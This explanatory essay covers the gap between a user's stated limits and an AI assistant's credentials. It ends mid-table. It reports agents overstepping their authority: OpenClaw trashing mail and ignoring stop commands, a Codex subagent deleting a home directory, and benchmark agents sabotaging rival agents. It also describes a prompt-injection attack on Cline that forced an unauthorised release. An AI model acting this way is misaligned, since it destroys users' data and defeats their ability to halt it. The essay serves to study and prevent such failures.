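# Read-only access for AI assistants: when the user's limits are narrower than the credentials

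## What the user says and what the credentials allow

An AI assistant with account access is a language model connected to a person's email, calendar or chat. It can search and read their contents and, if the connection allows, also send messages, delete items and invite people. Two things limit the assistant. One is the stated limit, a restriction the user gives in words, such as "do not send messages without asking". The other is the credential, such as a password, browser session or access token, which proves to the service that a request is authorized. The two need not match, and the credential often permits much more than the stated limit does.

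The best-known case dates from February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from some of her other accounts when she pointed it at her personal inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, added "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on what she called her toy inbox, but on the real one the agent began to trash mail in bulk.

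Yue's screenshots, described in Willison (2026), show the agent running mail commands in a terminal, one of them under a comment that begins "Nuclear option". At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

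Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) wrote in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox. The researcher Kate Crawford repeated this on the main stage of Mobile World Congress, according to Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026). TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) puts the number at more than 200 emails, while IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* puts it in the thousands. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. Hindustan Times printed the agent's later reply to Yue, which gives "hundreds", trashed and archived. That is probably the best figure to use, though it comes from a language model and not from a count of the mailbox.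 Archived emails also stay in the account, so "deleted" may overstate the loss.

Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which caused the agent to lose her instruction. A model can take in only a fixed amount of text per request, called its context window. Standing instructions, tool definitions, messages and tool results all count against that amount, according to Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*, which covers another agent product. Every email an agent reads therefore takes up part of the window. Near the limit, the software performs context compaction, summarising the older turns into one entry and keeping the recent messages intact, according to OpenClaw's *Compaction*. An instruction from early in a long session then survives only if the summary includes it. The toy inbox presumably never filled the window, which would explain why weeks of testing didn't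 reveal the problem.

The explanation fits, but it is Yue's own diagnosis, and she did not treat it as complete. Another user suspected that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* includes Yue's reply that she had deleted every such line she could find but might have missed something. The agent later said, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", but this is weak evidence against a lost instruction, because Yue's question had just restated the rule.

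Compaction does not easily explain the failed stop commands either, because they were only minutes old. A likelier cause is the harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and carries out its tool calls. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". None of her messages was just that word. The release notes of OpenClaw (2026) for version 2026.2.24, which the Openclaw Newsletter listed in the same issue as her case, add "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt a run. Yue had typed both. Before that release, the harness seems to have passed them to the model as ordinary chat.

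### From the sentence to the account

A request passes through several pieces of software before anything happens in a mailbox.

1. The user types a sentence. The harness places it in the model's context window, next to its own standing instructions and a list of tools such as "search mail".
2. The model produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, which names a tool and fills in the details, for instance the search terms.
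3. The harness runs the tool call or, if someone has configured it to do so, first asks the user.
4. The connector, the component that links the assistant to the account and offers it those tools, turns the call into a request to the service and attaches an access token.
5. The service checks the token. If the token is valid and covers the request, the service carries the request out; otherwise it returns an error.
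6. The result goes back into the context window, and the model produces its next piece of text.

An access token is a string that a service issues to let an app act on an account without the password. It carries scopes, named permissions such as "read mail" or "send mail". The user grants these when connecting the app, usually by clicking through a consent screen, and the app can then keep acting on the account.

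Yue's harness was OpenClaw, and her connector was gog, a command-line program for Google accounts whose commands appear in her screenshots. According to pkg.go.dev's *gogcli* (2026), the program's documentation from the month before, the user signs in to Google once in a browser, and gog stores a long-lived token in the computer's keychain ("authenticate once, use indefinitely"). Unless the user asks for less, gog requests a scope that covers the whole mailbox. It also has a read-only option, under which any attempt to change something fails with an insufficient-scopes error.

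The user's stated limit has no effect at the fifth step, when Google receives a request to move certain messages to the trash, with a valid token attached. Google does not receive Yue's instruction to wait and cannot look it up. The reports don't list the scopes she had granted, but those scopes must have allowed changes to the mailbox, since the messages were moved to the trash. With a read-only token, the same commands would have failed whether or not her instruction had survived compaction.

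The two limits also last for different lengths of time. Yue's sentence existed in one session's context window. The token was stored outside the session, so summarising could not alter it.

### The permission gap

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, gives this mismatch a formal definition. Let P be the set of actions that the harness permits, and let D, a subset of P, be the set that the instructions assign. The gap is the set difference

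P \ D = the actions in P that are not in D,

and a violation is any action in P \ D that changes something. Kanchi wrote this for several agents that share one company system, but the definition works equally well for one agent and one mailbox. For a personal assistant it helps to spell P out a little further. An action takes effect only if the harness runs it and the service accepts it, so P, the permitted actions, contains what both would carry out. Narrowing either one shrinks P. The authorised actions, D, are those that the user has actually assigned or approved. The permission gap is what remains of P once D is taken away.

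Kanchi argues that people routinely confuse technical permission with delegation. Technical permission means that the platform will not stop an action, and access control enforces it. Delegation means that someone assigned the work, and among people only process, review and convention enforce it. An engineer with access to live systems who restarts another team's service unasked has caused an incident, even though nothing blocked the restart. Similarly, the actions permitted to Yue's agent (P) included trashing mail, but the actions delegated to it (D) were only looking and suggesting.

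Kanchi argues that this gap comes from how organisations work, not from misconfiguration. Companies grant permissions by role and change them slowly, but the tasks they assign change by the hour, and no organisation issues new access policies for every ticket. This is convincing for a large engineering team, but less so for one person whose assistant does the same job every morning. That task hardly changes, so the user can narrow the credential to fit it once, if the service offers a suitable scope. Kanchi accepts a similar limit, saying that the argument does not cover agents tightly confined to a single task.

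Outsiders can also exploit the gap. Kanchi cites the Cline project, a coding tool with millions of users, where an agent's only task was to sort incoming issue reports, but it shared credentials with the system that publishes releases. An attacker caused an unauthorised release of the tool through prompt injection, which is text in a message or page that the assistant reads and treats as an instruction. Sorting issues did not require permission to publish, and with a narrower credential the same attack could have done much less damage.

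Under this definition, a violation has to change something, so an agent does not commit one by reading messages outside its task. That suits company systems better than private mail, where a user may well consider such reading a violation.

### Maya's ten actions

Maya, an invented user, connects an assistant to Gmail, Google Calendar and Slack, her team's chat service. She accepts the permissions that the connectors request, and her credentials then permit ten actions. She types, "Each morning tell me what needs an answer. Do not send messages without asking."

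| Action | Service | Under Maya's sentence | Can another person see or receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Gmail | Authorised | No |
| Read mail | Gmail | Authorised | No |
| Read calendar | Google Calendar | Authorised | No |
| Read messages | Slack | Authorised | No |
| Send mail | Gmail | Needs her consent | Yes |
| Post a message | Slack | Needs her consent | Yes |
| Label mail | Gmail | Not addressed | No |
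| Write a draft | Gmail | Not addressed | No |
| Delete mail | Gmail | Not addressed | No |
| Create an event with guests | Google Calendar | Not addressed | Yes |

P has ten members and D has four, so six actions lie in the permission gap. Two of the six can leave it, one instance at a time. If Maya approves a particular email, only that email joins D. Strictly speaking, the members of both sets are single actions, and the row "send mail" stands for every message the assistant could send.

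The other four are in the gap because Maya has neither assigned nor approved them, though she has not clearly forbidden them either. She might welcome a draft reply if she wants to know what needs an answer. An event with guests is harder to judge. It is an outward action, meaning one that another person can see or receive, because each guest gets an invitation, but Maya may not have been thinking of invitations when she wrote "messages". Her sentence does not mention deletion, the action that took Yue by surprise.

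The figure of ten is also a simplification. The January documentation of gog lists commands for all eight Google actions in the table, as well as for turning on automatic forwarding, giving another person access to the mailbox and setting an out-of-office reply. The last three actions also belong to P where the account and the token allow them, and few users would think to mention them in an instruction.

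### Four places for a limit

Maya can put a limit in any of four places along the route from her sentence to her account.

| Place | Who enforces it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | The model, by keeping to the words | Compaction, unclear wording, prompt injection, or a model that does not comply |
| The harness's approval setting | The harness, by asking the user before it runs a chosen tool call | A user who approves without reading, or a tool that the setting leaves out |
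| A policy gateway | Software between assistant and account, which holds the credential and allows or refuses each action by fixed rules | A second route to the account, or harm done through an action that the rules allow |
| The credential | The service, by refusing requests outside the token's scopes | Scopes broader than the task, or another, wider token within the assistant's reach |

After the deletions, Yue's agent wrote her rule into a file named MEMORY.md and described it to her as a hard rule. Tom's Hardware notes that the file's contents survive compaction, so the change addresses the failure that Yue identified. But the rule is still text that a model has to follow, in a file that the agent itself can edit. Models sometimes fail to follow such text even when no compaction is involved, and how often they do so can be measured separately.

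Software can also fall between two rows. The newer documentation for the mail program, OpenClaw's *gogcli* (2026), describes a list of exactly which commands may run, a setting that blocks sending, and a server for AI tools that stays read-only until someone authorises writes. These are fixed rules outside the model, much as in a gateway. But several of them are command-line options, which an agent that writes its own commands can leave out. The documentation also describes special builds that address this by locking the policy in. Even then, an agent with a terminal on the same machine may find another program that can reach the account.

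Another limit is that a gateway can let through false information when the action itself is authorized. In one simulated setting from Kanchi's experiments, two agents with separate incidents to resolve competed for the same slot. A rule-based monitor refused every action on the other agent's incident, as its design guaranteed. But because each agent had authority over its own incident, the monitor allowed one to exaggerate its incident's severity and so push the other incident back. In Maya's case, a gateway could confirm that she had approved an email to a client but would not detect that the email gave the wrong date.

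The credential is the firmest of the four places to set a limit, and the least flexible. The service either accepts a type of request or refuses it, and a scope can't express "only after asking". If Maya never needs the assistant to send anything, she can leave out the permission to send, and the limit will no longer depend on her instruction. If she wants it to send some messages with her consent, the token has to permit sending, and the harness or a gateway has to request her approval. So far she has done neither. Her limit on sending exists only as an instruction, and she has set no limit on deleting mail in any of the four places.

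## Turning the instruction into a list of allowed actions

Access scopes and approval settings apply to named actions such as "send mail" or "create event". Maya mentioned only sending, so she needs a list that covers the other actions too before she can use either control.

Such a list needs only four verdicts. "Allow" means the assistant may act without asking. "Allow as a draft" means it may prepare something, but Maya takes the last step. "Ask first" means Maya approves each action after seeing its contents and recipients. "Never" means the assistant doesn't take the action or ask to take it.

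A credential can enforce "never" but not "ask first", so "never" is the safer choice for any action she doesn't need.

Two common instructions produce very different lists:

| Action | "Read-only" | "Do not send without asking" |
|---|---|---|
| Search and read | Allow | No verdict |
| Write a draft | Never | No verdict |
| Label mail | Never | No verdict |
| Send mail or post a message | Never | Ask first |
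| Create an event with guests | Never | Ask first, if an invitation counts as a message |
| Delete mail | Never | No verdict |

"Read-only" is enough to fill in every row because it allows reading and rules out everything else, including drafts that Maya might want. "Do not send without asking" restricts only sending and leaves the other actions open. Her request for a morning summary fills in only the first row.

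### Actions that reach other people

Many actions reach other people even though they don't look like sending a message. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, a help page on linking the assistant Claude to a Google account, lists several. Claude can create, change and delete calendar events, edit attendee lists, accept or decline invitations, and share files. By default it asks for approval before each action, but the page doesn't list which of these notify someone. That depends on the service, and Google and Slack usually behave as follows.

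| Action | What another person notices | Can Maya suppress it? |
|---|---|---|
| Create an event with guests | An email invitation and an entry in the guest's calendar | The email, yes; the entry can still appear |
| Accept or decline an invitation | The new answer in the guest list, often with an email to the organiser | Not the answer; the organiser's settings govern the email |
| Turn on an automatic reply | An email to people who write to her | Only in part, by limiting replies to her contacts or organisation |
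| Add a forwarding filter | A request to confirm the address, then a copy of each matching email | No |
| Share a file | An email, and the file among those shared with that person | The email, in most cases; not the access |
| React to a Slack message | An emoji that everyone in the conversation can see | No, though she can remove it later |
| Return a read receipt | Confirmation to the sender that someone opened the email | Sometimes, depending on her organisation's Gmail settings; Slack has no read receipts |

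Other people may discover an action even if no email is sent. A guest who gets no invitation may still find the meeting in their calendar, and a colleague may come across a shared file weeks later. Maya should therefore ask whether anyone else can find the result, not just whether they get a notice. Changing or deleting an event with guests also affects their calendars.

The connector may also control whether guests get an email. Google Calendar's programming interface lets the calling software set this option, and Maya may never see it. She can check what happens by having the assistant invite a second address of her own.

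Automatic replies and forwarding filters need more caution than the other actions because they keep working after the session ends. Maya can read a single email before approving it, but approving a forwarding filter means consenting to copies of emails that nobody has written yet. "Ask first" therefore gives her little protection, and she rarely needs an assistant to set up either one, so "never" is the better verdict for both.

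### Can Maya undo it?

Whether others notice is half of the test. The other half is whether Maya can restore things afterwards. Together they sort most actions:

| | Maya can undo it | Maya can't undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else notices | Add a label, write a draft: allow | Empty the trash: never |
| Someone else notices | Create an event, share a file, add a reaction: ask first | Send an email: ask first, or allow only as a draft |

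Actions in the lower left cell are harder to undo than they seem, because once someone else has noticed one, Maya can usually correct it but not take it back. Cancelling an event may send the guests a second notice, and withdrawing a shared file doesn't remove what a colleague has already read or copied.

An archived Gmail message leaves the inbox but stays in the account, so archiving one message is easy to reverse. If an assistant archives 800 messages, they join years of older mail, and Maya has no easy way to tell which ones to bring back. Bulk archiving is reversible in practice only if the assistant first gives the whole batch its own label.

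Gmail permanently deletes messages after 30 days in the trash. If the assistant trashes a message by mistake and Maya doesn't notice in that time, the message is lost without any further action by the assistant. This is a good reason to treat moving mail to the trash as deletion.

Marking messages as read is the least obvious case, because nobody else notices and one click reverses it. But the unread mark may be Maya's only record of what she hasn't seen yet, and she can't reconstruct that record after a bulk change. An assistant can also mark messages as read just by opening them on Gmail's website, while a connector that fetches them through Gmail's API leaves them unread.

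The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave, contained an example resembling Summer Yue's case. A user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of promotional mail. In the recommended answer, the assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. The user had explicitly asked for deletion, so OpenAI evidently wanted models to check the method even when the goal was clear. The same edition recommended backups, trial runs and a log of completed actions before or alongside irreversible steps. A log would also solve the archiving and unread problems, provided it lists the individual messages.

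### Three readings of an instruction

Sorting actions by risk doesn't show whether Maya's instruction covers them. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether assistants fetch more private data than a request needs, distinguishes three readings of a request: what the user's literal words require, what this particular user would want, and what an organisation's policy permits.

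For the literal reading they define a minimal set, the smallest set of tools that is sufficient for the request. The excess is then

A_excess = A_actual \ A_minimal,

where A_actual is the set of tools that the assistant called. This is the same set difference as in the permission gap, but it counts what an assistant did and not what it could have done. If two minimal sets are equally small, the one that exposes fewer categories of personal data wins. In doubtful cases the smaller set wins.

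The best argument for this strict reading is that people can apply it consistently. Two trained annotators independently applied the rules to 240 requests and disagreed on 22. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.91 out of a possible 1. If two people working separately reach the same answer, Maya has a fair chance of predicting what a strict assistant will do.

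An assistant restricted in this way may do too little. For the request "Give me an update on my finances", the benchmark's minimal set contains only the checking account balance, though most people would probably expect their savings to be included. This happens because the benchmark rewords precise requests into vaguer ones but keeps the original minimal sets, so the set for a vague request can be narrower than its wording suggests.

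A helpful reading of the instruction avoids such results. Suppose a client asks Maya whether Thursday suits her. A strict assistant lists the email as needing an answer. A more helpful one also checks Thursday in her calendar and drafts a reply, which she would probably appreciate, but it has to guess what she wants. Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to imagine themselves as the user and judge 340 excess calls. The annotators considered 71.2% unwanted and only 11.8% wanted. They wanted none of the extra calls for precise requests and about one in six for vague ones. These calls only looked up data, whereas a wrong guess about an email or an invitation also affects the person who receives it.

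The same paper contains a simple model that helps with choosing between the two readings. Let θ be the probability that an action belongs to the request, c⁺ the cost of taking an unwanted action, and c⁻ the cost of leaving out a wanted one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − θ)c⁺, and not acting has an expected cost of θc⁻. Acting is cheaper when

θ > τ, with τ = c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺).

If an unwanted email is nine times as bad as a missing one, τ is 0.9, and the assistant should send only when it is more than 90% sure. For a calendar lookup, a missing one may be nine times as bad as an unwanted one, which makes τ 0.1. Zhang and colleagues use the model to interpret why assistants overreach, but don't claim it describes what happens inside a language model. It still offers users a sensible rule, which is to read the instruction generously for private, reversible actions and strictly for outward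 or irreversible ones.

The model leaves out the option of asking. Let q be the loss of Maya's time and attention from a question. Asking is worthwhile when q is lower than the expected losses from both acting and not acting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that q is 1, the loss from an unwanted email is 90 and the loss from a missing one is 10. At θ = 0.9, sending and not sending both have an expected loss of 9, so the assistant should ask. For a label where either mistake has a loss of 1, the better choice never has an expected loss above 0.5, so asking isn't worthwhile. If Maya almost never wants an action, asking about it has a higher expected loss than leaving it out, which justifies a verdict of "never". The method assumes that the assistant estimates θ well. Prompt injection can push that estimate up, so Maya should fix the verdicts for risky actions in advance.

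A literal reading can also be too loose. "Do not send messages" doesn't forbid a calendar invitation with a long note in its description, even though the guest receives the note. The assistant should therefore interpret permissions narrowly and prohibitions broadly. Maya's restriction on messages then also covers invitations, shared files and reactions.

The organisation's policy sets a separate limit. Maya's employer may prohibit forwarding work mail to private addresses, and her consent can't override that. According to Anthropic, the owners of an organisation on Claude's Team or Enterprise plan decide whether members can let certain actions run without being asked each time. Even when the policy permits an action, Maya still has to authorise it. If she explicitly asks for a forward that the policy forbids, the action breaks the policy but stays within her literal instruction. Zhang and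 colleagues treat literal excess as the widest category, containing all unwanted and harmful excess, but this case falls outside it.

### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also publish rules on how their models should read instructions. OpenAI added two for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. One required models to act within an agreed scope, and the other required them to control and communicate side effects. Because the agreement could be "explicit or implicit", a model might treat an action as agreed even if the user never mentioned it.

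In the October 2025 edition, a scope defined which sub-goals the assistant could pursue, which side effects were acceptable and when it had to stop for approval. OpenAI wanted assistants to record the scope in a semi-structured format, with fields such as allowed tools, maximum cost and latest time. This is close to the list Maya is making. The assistant had to stay within the scope even if going beyond it seemed to be in the user's interest. OpenAI also warned against scopes so narrow that users have to keep confirming trivial actions and start to approve everything automatically.

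The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, its foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and models should understand what people intend instead of simply following instructions literally. This moves towards the helpful reading, but OpenAI kept firm limits on it. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a business trip to London, where the model first proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, then must stay within those limits even if exceeding them would serve the user. thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes a passage saying that the model also may not treat its prediction of what someone will eventually want as "a decision the user has already made".

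Under a new note, which thezvi also reports, models should not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. The note would probably cover the invitation with a message in its description.

Two of the new edition's examples concern unclear authority. In one, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. Customer service makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers, and the model may not invent a death in the family. According to Clubic, it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In the other, a user who has asked the model to prevent impulsive orders of sweets later requests a chocolate cake. The model asks once, then places the order if the user confirms. A similar case could arise if Maya types "tell Tom I'm running late" a week after her original instruction. She clearly wants a message sent, but she hasn't seen its wording,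 so one question is reasonable.

thezvi would like users to be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, with an earlier rule that later requests can't easily lift. For account access, a token that can't send mail already does that.

The October edition also moved the rule on side effects from "root" level, which nobody can override in a conversation, to "user" level. thezvi regrets the change but cites an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no practical difference because users could already authorise side effects. That is plausible for Maya's own instructions, but the change may matter more for products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, because under the 2025 rules developers could also explicitly override user-level defaults. However, Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new text gives clearer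 guidance on authorisation.

According to thezvi, Anthropic relies more on character and judgement in its constitution for Claude, and less on rules of action, than OpenAI does. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should take no high-stakes action on its own that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked, and it should be especially willing to pause just before a potentially destructive step.

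The condition "would prohibit if asked" is useful for gaps like Maya's, since she never mentioned deletion but would surely have said no. It works less well for the event with guests, where her answer depends on the event. OpenAI's approach of agreeing on a scope beforehand would settle that case better, but it would require a longer conversation at the start. Under either document, the model has to rely partly on its own judgement for any action Maya leaves out. Both documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully match its text.

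### Maya's list

Maya can now decide on the four actions that her sentence left open.

Maya lets the assistant label messages because nobody else sees the labels and she can remove them. But Gmail also treats the inbox and the unread mark as labels, so an assistant that may change any label can also archive messages and mark them as read. She therefore lets it add labels with a distinct prefix and forbids all other label changes.

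Draft replies are marked "allow as a draft" because they are useful for a summary of what needs an answer and nobody receives them until she presses send. She still has to check the address line as well as the text, since it's easy to miss that a good reply is going to the wrong person.

The entry for deletion is "never", because a morning summary doesn't require it and a mistaken deletion may be permanent. If she later wants to clear out her mailbox, she can do it herself or write a separate instruction.

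An event with guests gets "ask first" because guests receive an invitation, and her rule about messages exists so that she can decide what other people receive from her. The assistant's question has to show the guest list, the time and the description.

| Action | Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Allow | For the summary |
| Read mail | Allow | Leave unread messages unread |
| Read calendar | Allow | For the summary |
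| Read Slack messages | Allow | For the summary |
| Label mail | Allow | Only add labels that begin with "AI" |
| Write a draft | Allow as a draft | Maya sends it herself |
| Send mail | Ask first | Show recipients and full text |
| Post a Slack message | Ask first | Show channel and full text |
| Create an event with guests | Ask first | Show guests, time and description |
| Delete mail | Never | Includes moving it to the trash |

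The list also needs a rule for everything outside these ten actions, such as forwarding filters, automatic replies and shared files. Maya borrows the strength of "read-only" here and closes off whatever she hasn't named. Her new instruction reads:

> Each morning, search and read my mail, calendar and Slack messages, and tell me what needs an answer. You may write draft replies and add labels that begin with "AI". Don't change other labels, archive anything or mark it as read. Ask me before you send an email, post in Slack or create an event with guests, and show me exactly what you'll send and who will receive it. Each approval covers one action. Never delete mail or move it to the trash. Don't take any action I haven't listed here. If you think one would help, tell me and I'll do it myself.

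## How well assistants keep to a limit that is only stated

Maya's new instruction covers far more than her first sentence did, but it still works only if the model follows it. In tests where no software enforced such limits, agents overstepped them in anywhere from none to more than a quarter of the tasks, depending on the test. Much of that spread seems to come from whether the user named the forbidden action.

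### How often agents overstep

*ACT ON YOUR BEHALF, BEYOND YOUR AUTHORIZATION* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthorizationBench, the broadest of these tests. The team built it from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had asked, drawn from news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents and research papers. (A different team, Zhang and colleagues, made the OVERACT benchmark.)

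Each case became a contract with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions outside the assignment. In one, a user wants to know why some code won't compile and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the right fix, but it also breaches the limit by posting sensitive code in a forum reply from the user's account.

The team expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks in ten domains, including office work, travel and healthcare, by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. The simulated accounts don't block the forbidden action, but the agent can finish every task without it. A simulated user replies only when the agent writes, and turns down any forbidden action the agent proposes.

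The team tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 286 × 8 × 3 = 6,864 runs. A run counted as a breach if the agent took any of the listed forbidden actions. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the logs and agreed with a human annotator on 97 of 100 sampled runs.

Agents breached the limit in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. The harness also made a difference. GPT-5.6 Sol breached the limit in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

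Of the runs that completed the task, 19.1% contained a breach, which a user who checks only the result would miss. A few agents broke the limit and still didn't complete the task. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to find a quarterly target in its workspace. It searched the home directory outside the workspace instead, read a private finance file there, and ran out of steps before finishing.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond the authorisation. This is too strong for everyday use, because every task in the benchmark contains a situation that has already tempted an agent, or a variation on one, and Maya's inbox may contain none on a quiet day. In other ways the benchmark probably undercounts breaches. It doesn't count breaches that the contract didn't list, and it stops each run after about five minutes or 35 turns, so it captures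 few problems that develop over a long session. The figures are better suited to comparing conditions than to predicting how often Maya's assistant will overstep.

They also concern limits that the agent had to infer from the assignment, because the team kept out of the tasks any text that named the forbidden action or warned against it. Maya's first sentence likewise didn't mention deletion, so that limit also had to be inferred.

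*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents keep to limits that the user states outright, using 600 office tasks. In one task, an agent has to check vendor payments and prepare a batch, but may not issue, confirm or post anything before the user approves. The agent has the tools for these reserved actions as well as for the preparation, and no one tries to trick it. Agents working alone took a reserved action in 0% to 1% of tasks, depending on which of five models they ran on.

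Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It overstepped in 1.0% of tasks when the user had stated the limit and in 15.4% of AuthorizationBench runs. These rates aren't directly comparable, because AuthorizationBench also puts agents under deliberate pressure and uses other harnesses. But the explicit limit is the most obvious difference, and the one that Maya controls. Her new instruction names deletion, archiving and marking mail as read. Her general ban on unlisted actions covers everything else, but it is probably weaker, since the assistant has to recognise that the ban applies.

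### What pushes an agent past the limit

Zhang and colleagues distinguish 14 kinds of pressure, and 12 of them involve no attacker. The instruction may be vague about where the task stops, or the assistant's memory may still contain an old permission. The assistant may come across an urgent item close to the task. A colleague without any authority may call the extra step reasonable. The material may be too large for the context window, as Summer Yue believed hers was.

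A study compared agents on 87 pairs of tasks, with an ordinary pressure in one version and a prompt injection in the other. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under injection. Developers may have trained their models more to resist attacks than to curb eagerness, though the study didn't examine the cause. Each breach is still more dangerous under injection, because an attacker can choose the most damaging action.

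Agents were only slightly more careful, if at all, when the stakes were higher. Across 91 other pairs, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs where the forbidden action would cause direct harm and in 20.8% where it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Maya can't assume that her assistant will be more careful with a serious step than with a trivial one.

Vague requests have a much clearer effect. For OVERACT, Zhang and colleagues gave seven models 240 tasks, each in a precise, a moderate and a vague wording, and counted the tools that the models called. Their main measure is

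tool-count ratio = |A_actual| / |A_minimal|,

the number of tools called divided by the number needed. The average ran from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Precise requests kept the ratio close to 1, while vague ones pushed it to 2.7, although the same tools would have sufficed.

Email and calendar tasks had the lowest ratio of the eight domains, at 1.27, which is mildly reassuring for Maya. But each domain had only six tools, and a real connector may have many more. When the researchers gave two of the models ten related tools, the ratio for moderate and vague requests was 3.60, and with 15 tools it rose to 4.21.

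Their explanation uses the threshold τ from Maya's choice between a strict and a generous reading. Let r = c⁻/c⁺ be the cost of leaving out a needed call relative to the cost of making an unneeded one. The threshold then becomes

τ = 1/(1 + r).

Suppose skipping a needed lookup is four times as bad as making an unnecessary one. Then r is 4 and τ is 0.2, so the assistant calls every tool it rates more than 20% likely to be needed. For "What's in my calendar on Thursday?", its estimates might be 0.95 for the calendar, 0.10 for mail and 0.05 for Slack, so it makes one call. For "How does Thursday look?", they might be 0.90, 0.40 and 0.30, so it makes three. If the calendar alone would have answered the second question, the ratio is 3. If the two errors were equally bad, τ would be 0.5 and the assistant would make only one call for the second question too.

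The account fits the data, including the finding that lowering the temperature, which makes a model's output less random, didn't reduce the excess. But the researchers calibrated the account after seeing the results, so the fit is weaker evidence for it.

How a task is presented also matters. In the main experiment of Kanchi, a preprint by a single author, two copies of the same model each had a software release to finish on shared machines. Each was assigned only its own jobs but could cancel the other's. Kanchi varied whether the agents competed for reward, whether the prompt listed acting against the other's jobs as an option, and whether it stated the payoff. The table gives the number of runs, out of 52 for each combination, in which an agent interfered with the other's work.

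| Condition | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option not listed (four combinations, same count in each) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed, no competition, payoff unstated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed, no competition, payoff stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Listed, competition, payoff unstated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Listed, competition, payoff stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The tool for interfering was available in every condition, but agents used it only when the prompt listed interfering as an option. However, GLM-5 returned no text in about a third of its calls in two of the conditions where the prompt did not list that option, so some of its zero counts for interference may reflect missing answers. In a smaller, earlier test, GLM-5 also interfered in one of ten runs without a listed option, although the paper's text says that no model did.

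Maya's assistant has no rival and no score to beat, so the high counts at the bottom of the table don't apply to her. The rows without competition are closer to her situation, and in those, two of the three models occasionally went past the limit when a benefit was stated. In her mailbox, the benefit might come from a connector whose search results end with an offer to archive all matches and free up space. That is very different from a simulated software release, but she would lose little by avoiding such a connector.

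A limit can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. In tests by Xu and colleagues, teams with a supervising agent took reserved actions in 11.7% of tasks on average. The rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three. In more than 70% of the cases where the limit was lost, it was lost at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task in its own words.

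When GPT-5.6 Sol supervised copies of itself, the agents took reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks. The limit often didn't reach the copies, but they held back anyway. When it supervised the weaker GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate was 24.9%. Xu and colleagues also describe a case from July 2026 in which a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory.

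Like context compaction, a handoff replaces the user's words with a model's paraphrase. The results therefore make Yue's diagnosis more plausible, although the study didn't test compaction. Maya can check whether her assistant passes work to subagents. If it does, the figure of at most 1% doesn't apply to it.

### What helps, and by how much

More reasoning does not reliably keep assistants within a stated limit. In AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped in an average of 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. The effect varied by model, with the rate falling from 17.0% to 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and rising from 16.2% to 19.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.

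The wording of the prompt helps reduce excess reading. Zhang and colleagues compared five additions to the prompt. The first row of the table averages their published figures for the seven models.

| Addition to the prompt | Tool-count ratio | Share of needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 0.93 |
| Use only the tools on this list (exactly those needed) | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Do only what the user explicitly requests | 1.42 | 0.89 |
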